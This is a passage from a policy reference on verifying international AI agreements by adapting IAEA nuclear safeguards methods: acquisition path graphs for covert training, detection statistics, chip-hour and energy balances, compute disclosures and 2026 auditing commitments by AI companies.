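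The political objection was that the IAEA would treat states unequally. VCDNP's *Lexical History of the State level Concept* (2021) reports that the dispute became heated in 2012 and was still unresolved at the time of publication. Rockwood describes the response to the 2013 report as "decidedly vitriolic" and notes that some states used it to question safeguards in place since the early 1990s. Many states also objected to mentioning the concept in that year's safeguards resolution, according to Arms Control Law's *VERTIC Paper on the IAEA GC Safeguards Resolution* (2013).

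The IAEA answered that it would consider only six factors about a state, such as its nuclear facilities and its cooperation with inspectors, and would not use them to "rate or grade States." It also promised to follow the same process for every state with the same type of agreement, and said the concept created no new obligations.

The same process can still produce very different inspections. In 2014, the 53 states with tailored inspection plans held 75% of the nuclear material under safeguards and used about half of the safeguards budget. Another 55 states, which had accepted only the basic comprehensive agreement, held 2% of the material and used more than 20% of the budget. Inspecting a given amount of material therefore cost roughly 15 times as much in the second group. Some of the difference probably reflects the fixed cost of inspecting even a small program.

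The IAEA uses acquisition path analysis only for states whose agreements cover all their peaceful nuclear material. In the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, it inspects only selected facilities and analyzes only how material could leave them. An AI agreement that used the full method on these two countries would therefore go further than the IAEA does.

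*Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification*, by Allen, Dreicer and colleagues, reports a 2014 exercise to test whether the IAEA's method could be extended to arms control.

### An AI path graph

The adaptation below is this reference's own, and all its times and detection chances are invented.

The worked case needs an extra rule, because its parties have agreed only to declare large training runs. Suppose they also ban any AI system that can find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software without human help, as measured by an agreed test. Every path ends at a system with this capability.

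The points in the graph are now things a party can hold, such as chips or a model, and the arrows are the steps between them. A "strong model" here means one that needs only a little further training to reach the banned capability.

| Step | What the party has afterwards | Months | Chance of detection | Main trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain undeclared chips | Chips | 6 | 40% | Gap in sales records |
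| Build an undeclared site for them | Working site | 6 | 50% | Construction and heat |
| Train at the undeclared site | Strong model | 3 | 5% | Accounts from staff |
| Train secretly at a declared site | Strong model | 3 | 30% | Unexplained chip-hours |
| Rent computing abroad | Rented capacity | 1 | 30% | Payments and customer records |
| Train on the rented chips | Strong model | 3 | 40% | Cloud companies' job records |
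| Copy another developer's weights | Strong model | 5 | 40% | Large outgoing transfer |
| Download an open model | Weaker model | 0 | 0% | None |
| Train the strong model further | Banned system | 2 | 10% | Accounts from staff |
| Train the open model further | Banned system | 10 | 10% | Accounts from staff |

The 30% chance of detecting a secret run at a declared site is close to the 27% calculated earlier for random monthly visits to 2 of the 20 sites.

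There are five paths through this graph. For the undeclared site, the steps take 6 + 6 + 3 + 2 = 17 months. The chance that the verifier misses all four steps is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.9, or 26%, so the chance that it detects at least one is 74%. These figures assume that the steps happen one after another and that the chances of detection are independent. A gap in the chip records would also help the verifier find the site, so the true chance of detection could be higher.

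If the parties install fast power meters at the declared sites, the chance of detecting a secret run there rises from 30% to 90%. The party conducting the run also has to disguise it, so the run takes about twice as much computation and, with the same number of chips, six months instead of three.

| Path | Time without meters | Detection without meters | Time with meters | Detection with meters |
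|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret training at a declared site | 5 months | 37% | 8 months | 91% |
| Training on rented chips abroad | 6 months | 62% | 6 months | 62% |
| Copied weights | 7 months | 46% | 7 months | 46% |
| Open model with further training | 10 months | 10% | 10 months | 10% |
| Training at an undeclared site | 17 months | 74% | 17 months | 74% |

Without meters, the quickest path is secret training at a declared site, and the least detectable is further training of an open model. With meters, secret training at a declared site becomes the third-quickest path and the most likely to be detected, and renting chips abroad becomes the quickest. Meters don't affect further training of an open model, which remains the least detectable path.

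The verifier might do better by watching a step that several paths share. Four of the five paths end with further training of a strong model. If the verifier could raise the chance of detecting that step from 10% to 50%, without using the meters, each of the four paths would have at least a 65% chance of being detected. With the meters, the path that uses copied weights has only a 46% chance.

That improvement may be unrealistic. If further training takes 1% of the computation in a run at the threshold, 320 H100s can do it in 90 days and draw only about 0.4 megawatts. The IAEA's priorities conflict here, because further training is on more paths than any other step and is closest to the banned system, but the verifier has little ability to detect it.

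The graph would look different for another party. A party with only 1,000 H100s would take years to finish a large run on its own chips, so analysts could drop the path that relies on a secret run at a declared site and focus on the others. A party with a large domestic chip industry would need more factory inspections. It might complain about unequal treatment, as IAEA members did, so before anyone calculates the results, negotiators should agree on which facts can affect the inspection plan.

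### How much detection is enough?

A path with a 74% chance of detection might deter a state if it is slow enough. Listner and colleagues calculate this by setting the value of succeeding on the quickest path at 1 and making longer paths proportionally less valuable. A path that takes twice as long has a value *d* of 0.5. In their full method, length also includes difficulty and cost, but this example uses time alone.

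If *b* is the cost to the state of being caught and β is the chance that the verifier misses the violation, the state's expected gain is:

*d*β − *b*(1 − β)

The state gains nothing on average when the chance of detection equals *d* / (*d* + *b*). If we ignore false alarms, a higher chance should deter it.

The value of *b* is a political judgment. Under the IAEA's older inspection criteria, a 90% chance of detection counts as "high." If negotiators want that level for the quickest path, *b* is one ninth, meaning the state would lose very little by being caught. Without meters, the open-model path would need an 82% chance of detection but has only 10%. The undeclared site needs 73% and has 74%, so it is the only path with enough detection.

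The power meters slow down the quickest path, which makes the other paths more valuable by comparison and raises the target for the undeclared site to 76%. The site's 74% is then no longer enough, although nothing about the site has changed. A verifier could avoid this by measuring the value of every path against a fixed time, such as one year.

Stronger penalties would lower the detection targets. If being caught hurt the state as much as success on the quickest path would benefit it, the quickest path would need only a 50% chance of detection and the open-model path 33%. The open-model path's 10% chance of detection would still be far too low.

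The results are also sensitive to the time estimates, as Kim and colleagues would expect. If further training of the open model took four months instead of ten, that path would be the quickest and the least detectable. A developer could cause this just by releasing a better open model.

### Where the nuclear analogy breaks down

Every path in the IAEA's analysis ends with material that a state could use in a weapon. A state can't build a bomb without that material, and inspectors can weigh it. They also have an agreed "significant quantity," roughly the amount that might be enough for one nuclear device.

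Negotiators have not agreed on an equivalent end point for AI. They could choose a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which is measurable, but Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less compute. A score on a capability test is closer to what the parties care about, but it can change when someone gives the same model better tools. Until negotiators agree, two analysts could draw the same graph and disagree about whether a party had reached the end point.

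The IAEA also bases its goals for detecting a diversion on how long it would take to make a weapon from the material. Inspectors should detect a diversion within one month for material that is ready to use, three months for usable material still inside irradiated fuel, and a year for material that needs much more processing.

The invented AI graph gives similar deadlines. A party that has just obtained undeclared chips still needs 11 months to reach the banned capability, so a check every few months could catch it, but a party that has copied a strong model's weights needs only two months. If the copied model already has the capability, the party can use it almost at once, and no inspection schedule would be fast enough.

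Copying causes another difficulty because it leaves the original weights in place, whereas diverted uranium goes missing from its source. The developer may not know that anyone took the weights, and counting its files would not reveal the copying.

The two paths that start from existing weights also avoid most of the physical layers, because somebody else has already bought the chips, built the data center and done the large training run. A verifier could monitor every large data center in the world and still miss both paths.

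An AI graph would need updating much more often than a nuclear one. The IAEA set out in 2014 to revise its 53 existing state plans and finished in 2016, according to NTI. In AI, a new training method or open model could change the ranking of the paths within weeks.

Deciding which paths are technically plausible is also harder for AI. The IAEA can rely on decades of nuclear engineering, while AI analysts have to guess what future methods will allow and may be tempted to include every frightening possibility. Panda and McKeon warn against such worst-case thinking in verification. An analyst could reduce the problem by requiring evidence for each step, such as a published experiment, and listing more speculative paths separately.

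The method is still useful for finding paths that an agreement doesn't cover. In this example, it would stop negotiators from assuming power meters had solved the problem. They could spend part of the inspection budget helping developers protect their weights, which would make the copying path slower and easier to detect.

Open models need a different remedy, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. The parties could require developers, before releasing a model's weights, to test how easily further training would give it the banned capability. This rule would not cover models that are already public, so the verifier would have to keep testing what people can do with them.

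## Cross-checking declarations against one another

A party that secretly trains a model at a declared site must account in its records for the chip-hours it uses. The verifier can look for those chip-hours by comparing the party's declarations with one another and with records that others keep. Nuclear inspectors have checked uranium and plutonium this way for decades, and their statistics show how accurate the records have to be.

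### Material unaccounted for

Operators of nuclear plants periodically measure all the material they have on hand. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines *material unaccounted for* (MUF) as the difference between the amount in the books and the amount measured:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 40. It should have 110. If the operator measures 107, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kilograms.

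For separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the MUF should be zero, and inspectors investigate any other value. With powders and liquids, some material sticks inside the equipment and every measurement is slightly wrong, so inspectors have to judge whether the MUF is larger than measurement error can explain. They use the MUF's *standard error*, σ, the typical size of that error.

The IAEA wants to detect the loss of one significant quantity, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. An advisory group proposed numerical detection goals in 1977, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. A common standard is a 95% chance of detection with 5% false alarms, which limits how large σ can be:

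1. If nobody has taken anything, the measured MUF varies around zero in a bell curve. Only 5% of results are above 1.645σ, so inspectors set the alarm there.
2. If somebody has taken an amount *L*, the results vary around *L* instead, and 95% of them are above *L* − 1.645σ.
3. For a 95% chance of an alarm, *L* − 1.645σ must be at least 1.645σ. The loss must therefore be at least 3.29σ, so σ can be no larger than *L* divided by about 3.3.

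To detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, inspectors need a standard error (σ) of 2.4 kilograms or less. For 25 kilograms of uranium-235, they need 7.6 kilograms or less. Burr, Bonner and colleagues note in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards* that the alarm is usually set at 2σ to 3σ. This reduces false alarms but raises the smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect to between 3.6σ and 4.6σ.

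Large plants can't meet the goal by measurement alone. In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005), Lyman cites a calculation for Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant. With a 1% measurement error and one stocktaking a year, a loss would have to reach 246 kilograms of plutonium, or more than 30 significant quantities, before the plant could detect it to the required standard. A loss of 8 kilograms would set off the alarm about 6% of the time, hardly more often than if no plutonium were missing.

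Explaining a gap can also take years. At a Japanese fuel plant in Tokaimura, the material unaccounted for (MUF) had grown to about 69 kilograms of plutonium by 1994, apparently because powder had collected inside the equipment. The instrument for measuring this powder had an error of about 15%, so the IAEA could not rule out that 8 kilograms were missing. The operator at first resisted cutting the equipment open. It later spent $100 million on cleaning and replacement, and announced in November 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kilograms.

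Accounting can also reveal losses that other systems miss. At Britain's Thorp plant, a pipe leaked about 190 kilograms of plutonium inside the building. The safeguards department gave the first warning in March 2005, when it noticed that the plant had measured less material than it should have received, but the leak had started eight months earlier.

### Four balances for AI

Computing power suits this kind of accounting better than most other inputs to AI. Baker and colleagues compare resources by how large their physical footprint is and how specialized they are for large-scale AI. AI chips rate high on both. Electricity also has a large footprint but many other uses, while data takes up little space.

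A verifier could keep four balances. The table applies them to the worked case over 90 days, assuming 1.3 kilowatts and $2 an hour for each chip:

| Balance | What the party had or used | What the verifier subtracts | Gap from one run at the threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Opening stock, plus chips made or bought, minus chips sold or retired | Chips that inspectors find installed | 32,000 | 1 million |
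| Chip-hours | Installed chips multiplied by hours | Logged work and idle time | 69 million | 2.16 billion |
| Energy | Metered electricity | Energy for declared work and idle chips | 90 GWh | 2,800 GWh |
| Money | Spending on computing | Expected cost of the declared computing | $140 million | $4.3 billion |

The gap in the chip balance would come from a cluster at an undeclared site, and the other three gaps would come from a secret run at a declared site. In every row, the gap is about 3.2% of the total.

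Chips can be counted individually, like sealed nuclear fuel assemblies, because each has a serial number. Once the verifier has allowed for deliveries in transit, the accounts should balance exactly. Totals for chip-hours, energy and money include estimates, as totals for plutonium powder do, so they may not balance exactly.

Idle time is an especially awkward estimate. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which 7% of a company's computing capacity is idle because of spare chips, downtime and new racks that have not started work. In the worked case, 7% is 151 million chip-hours, enough for more than two runs at the threshold, so the verifier has to check that chips recorded as idle were actually idle.

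### How a false entry shows up elsewhere

A party can make one balance close with a false entry, but the same entry often opens a gap in another:

| False entry | Balance that closes | Where the error appears |
|---|---|---|
| The run is logged as idle time | Chip-hours | Energy, because working chips draw much more power than idle ones |
| The run is logged as customer service | Chip-hours and energy | Money, because about $140 million of customer payments are missing |
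| A permitted run is logged with too many chip-hours | Chip-hours and energy | The run's speed, which is too low for the hardware |
| 32,000 chips at a declared site are left off the inventory | Chip-hours | Chips, in the sellers' records, and energy, because the site draws 42 megawatts too much |

These checks work best when different organizations keep the records. Burr and colleagues point out that international inspectors, unlike a plant's domestic accountants, consider that the operator might falsify the books. The inspectors therefore remeasure a sample of the operator's items. Someone verifying AI development could similarly compare a data center's logs with readings from the verifier's own meters and with the sellers' records. If one government controls the data center, the chipmaker and the power company, agreement among their records is much weaker evidence.

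The balances also differ in accuracy. The earlier experiments with power meters showed that an energy balance could miss more than one run at the threshold, even under favorable assumptions. The money balance is probably less accurate, because if the verifier's estimate of the price of a chip-hour is wrong by 10%, the total is off by $430 million, the cost of three runs at the threshold. The money balance could still expose a party that claimed to serve millions of customers but had almost no revenue.

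Baker and colleagues note that a cap on how much computing capacity a party owns does not require checks on how the party uses its chips. An agreement with only such a cap would therefore need only the chip balance.

### The 1% requirement

To detect 69 million missing chip-hours with 95% probability and 5% false alarms, the verifier needs a standard error of about 21 million. That is 1% of the 2.16 billion chip-hours that the declared chips offer in 90 days. Detection gets worse quickly as the error grows:

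| Standard error | In chip-hours | Smallest loss detected 95% of the time | Chance of detecting one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 11 million | 0.5 runs | Over 99% |
| 1% | 22 million | 1 run | 94% |
| 2% | 43 million | 2 runs | 48% |
| 3% | 65 million | 3 runs | 28% |
| 6% | 130 million | 6 runs | 13% |

The IAEA expects an error of 1% at plutonium reprocessing plants and 0.2% at uranium enrichment plants, so 1% is demanding but has precedents. If the party trains with 8-bit numbers, a run at the threshold takes only 35 million chip-hours, and the verifier must keep its error to 0.5%. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and the party trains with 16-bit numbers, the verifier must keep its error to 0.1%, half the error expected at an enrichment plant.

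More measurements do not always make the total more accurate. Burr and colleagues distinguish random errors, which vary from one measurement to the next, from systematic errors, which a group of measurements shares. If each of the 20 sites has an independent error of 4.5%, the errors partly cancel and the total is accurate to 1%. If the verifier overestimates the speed of every chip by 2%, the total is wrong by 2% no matter how many sites the verifier checks.

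Calculating a separate balance for each site would make a concentrated run much easier to find. One site offers 108 million chip-hours in 90 days, and the run would use 64% of them. With 20 separate tests, the verifier would have to raise the alarm threshold for each one to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, but could still detect the run with an error of 14% at each site. The 1% requirement therefore matters mainly for a run spread across many sites, which would also leave traces in the network traffic between them.

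A slow run is harder to detect. If the party spread the 69 million chip-hours over a year, about 17 million would be missing each quarter, which is less than the standard error of 21 million. To detect slow losses, the IAEA adds up the MUF from several periods. If the quarterly errors are independent, the standard error of the yearly total is 42 million, and the verifier has a 50% chance of detecting the run. If the same error recurs every quarter, the chance falls to about 21%.

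### Turning declared work into chip-hours

The chip-hour balance depends on knowing how long the declared work should have taken. Baker and colleagues suggest counting active chip-hours with electricity meters on each server's power supply, and protecting the meters with cameras and tamper-evident packaging. Inspectors would also look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. But the meters can't show how much useful work an active chip did, because a chip may achieve anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of its theoretical speed, depending on the task, the hardware and the software.

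Baker and colleagues offer three ways to deal with this.

**The verifier can assume the declared work was efficient.** It checks how many operations the work required and divides by the most a well-run chip could do in an hour, which gives the chip-hours needed. Suppose the party declares a permitted run of 5 × 10^25 operations and logs 69 million chip-hours for it. At 40% utilization, the run needs only 35 million, so the verifier would count the other 34 million as unaccounted for.

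The weakness is that an honest but inefficient developer would look the same. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumed utilization on what similar clusters have achieved, and helping developers reach it. The estimate has to be very accurate. If declared work takes up 93% of the party's chip-hours and the verifier assumes 41% utilization when the true figure is 40%, an honest party will appear to be missing 49 million chip-hours. Meta found that the speed of its Llama 3 training run varied by 1–2% with the time of day alone.

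**A verifier can estimate the number of operations from power readings** if it knows how much energy an operation takes. During training, chips often repeat calculations because that is faster than storing and retrieving the results. The repeated operations use power but don't add to the declared total, so the parties would have to agree on a limit for them. The method is easier to apply to inference, where chips normally don't need to repeat operations.

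To match each chip's activity to a declared job, the verifier works out what pattern of power use or network traffic the job should produce, then counts only the chip-hours that fit. A party might be able to compress a job into fewer chip-hours while keeping its pattern, and Baker and colleagues recommend more research on this.

The first and third methods can support each other. If a party finds a way to train faster than the verifier assumed, the change may show up as an unfamiliar power pattern.

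Shavit's random inspections of chip logs avoid the utilization problem, because a single snapshot that matches no declared run is evidence of a violation even if the totals are uncertain. However, the verifier has to trust the logging on every chip, while Baker and colleagues' methods can use external instruments.

### Verified compute disclosures

The proposals closest to a chip-hour balance come from researchers who want to slow AI development. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the reports. The auditors would confirm that the computing power they can see matches the report and that the company has none they can't see.

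Dean and Larsen describe how this might work:

1. The company logs every job, including the chips it used, how long it ran and who started it.
2. It converts the different chips to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents.
3. It sorts the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable, and estimates idle time.
4. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve and an estimated error rate.
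5. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The company would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it has classified as unrelated to capabilities. These would be chosen at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the computing it uses, which makes it hard to hide a large job in a small category. In Dean and Larsen's example, such projects use 4% of the company's computing, which would be 86 million chip-hours in the worked case. A secret run of 69 million chip-hours would make up 80% of that, so the sample would almost certainly include it. The auditor would still have to recognize that the run's description was false.

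The logs have a gap because some customers pay for private services that keep no record of their prompts, and Dean and Larsen would not require transcripts of that work. Baker and colleagues suggest that large customers could keep their own records and provide them on request, and estimate that storing the data would add only about 0.01% to the cost of running the model.

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic procedure could withstand a company determined to cheat. With additional auditing measures, they think they could "limit error to ~6%, even under significant adversarial pressure." This most likely means that a company's true allocation could differ from its disclosure by up to 6% of its total computing. In the worked case, 6% is 130 million chip-hours, enough for nearly two runs at the threshold. If 6% were instead a standard error, a company would have to hide about six runs before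 the verifier had a 95% chance of detecting the discrepancy.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies move computing away from capabilities research, which falls from 66% to 20% of the total in its example. An auditor could easily confirm a change that large even with an error of 6%. A strict cap would be harder to check. The blog version estimates that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. If the error is 6% of total computing, a company that appears to be at the cap could be using 21%, or 40% more than allowed. Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any particular detail of the proposal.

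### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Plutonium that goes missing still exists, so inspectors can look for it. At Tokaimura, the operator eventually recovered most of the material from its equipment. But an unused chip-hour leaves nothing behind, so if the records for March don't add up, the verifier has to rely on whatever meters and logs recorded at the time.

A kilogram of plutonium is also comparable from one plant to another, apart from differences in isotopic composition. But the same number of chip-hours can produce very different amounts of computation, and the same amount of computation can produce models of very different ability.

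Model weights can't have a useful balance at all, because copying a file leaves the opening and closing stocks the same.

The chip-hour and energy balances also cover only declared sites. The chip balance could reveal missing chips if sellers' records are complete, and the money balance might reveal payments for them, but neither would show where the chips were.

### After an alarm

If a verifier reconciles declarations every quarter and each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, each honest party has a 19% chance of at least one false alarm a year. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to an alarm with a request for clarification, as the IAEA does, then checking more of the chips, staff or jobs involved. If that doesn't settle the matter, the parties could let people inspect declarations that normally only software may read.

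In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the party switch off some or all of its declared clusters during the investigation. This would stop any violation on those clusters, but switching off all million chips would cost about $48 million a day at $2 per chip-hour. Baker and colleagues also mention partial penalties for ambiguous findings. These would discourage a party from building up a large violation out of many small gaps, but they might also penalize an honest party with poor records.

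### Declarations and auditors today

AI companies publish a lot about their models, but outsiders can check little of it. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers and found that only 21% were directly verifiable from the information released with them. Anthropic has published figures on how it divides its computing power, which are closer to the data needed for a chip-hour balance.

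Outside auditing is beginning. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves."

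The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to several, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

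The auditors have no deadline, and none of these commitments requires a company to account for its chips or chip-hours. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also focuses on safety and security practices at leading AI companies. An auditor who reviews those practices could learn whether a company tests its models before release without reconciling its computing logs.

The same auditors could check a chip-hour balance if companies gave them access to meters, job logs and purchase records. That would help the American government check American companies. A rival state would have less reason to trust an auditor the company had hired, unless the state's own inspectors could choose some of the records and repeat the checks.
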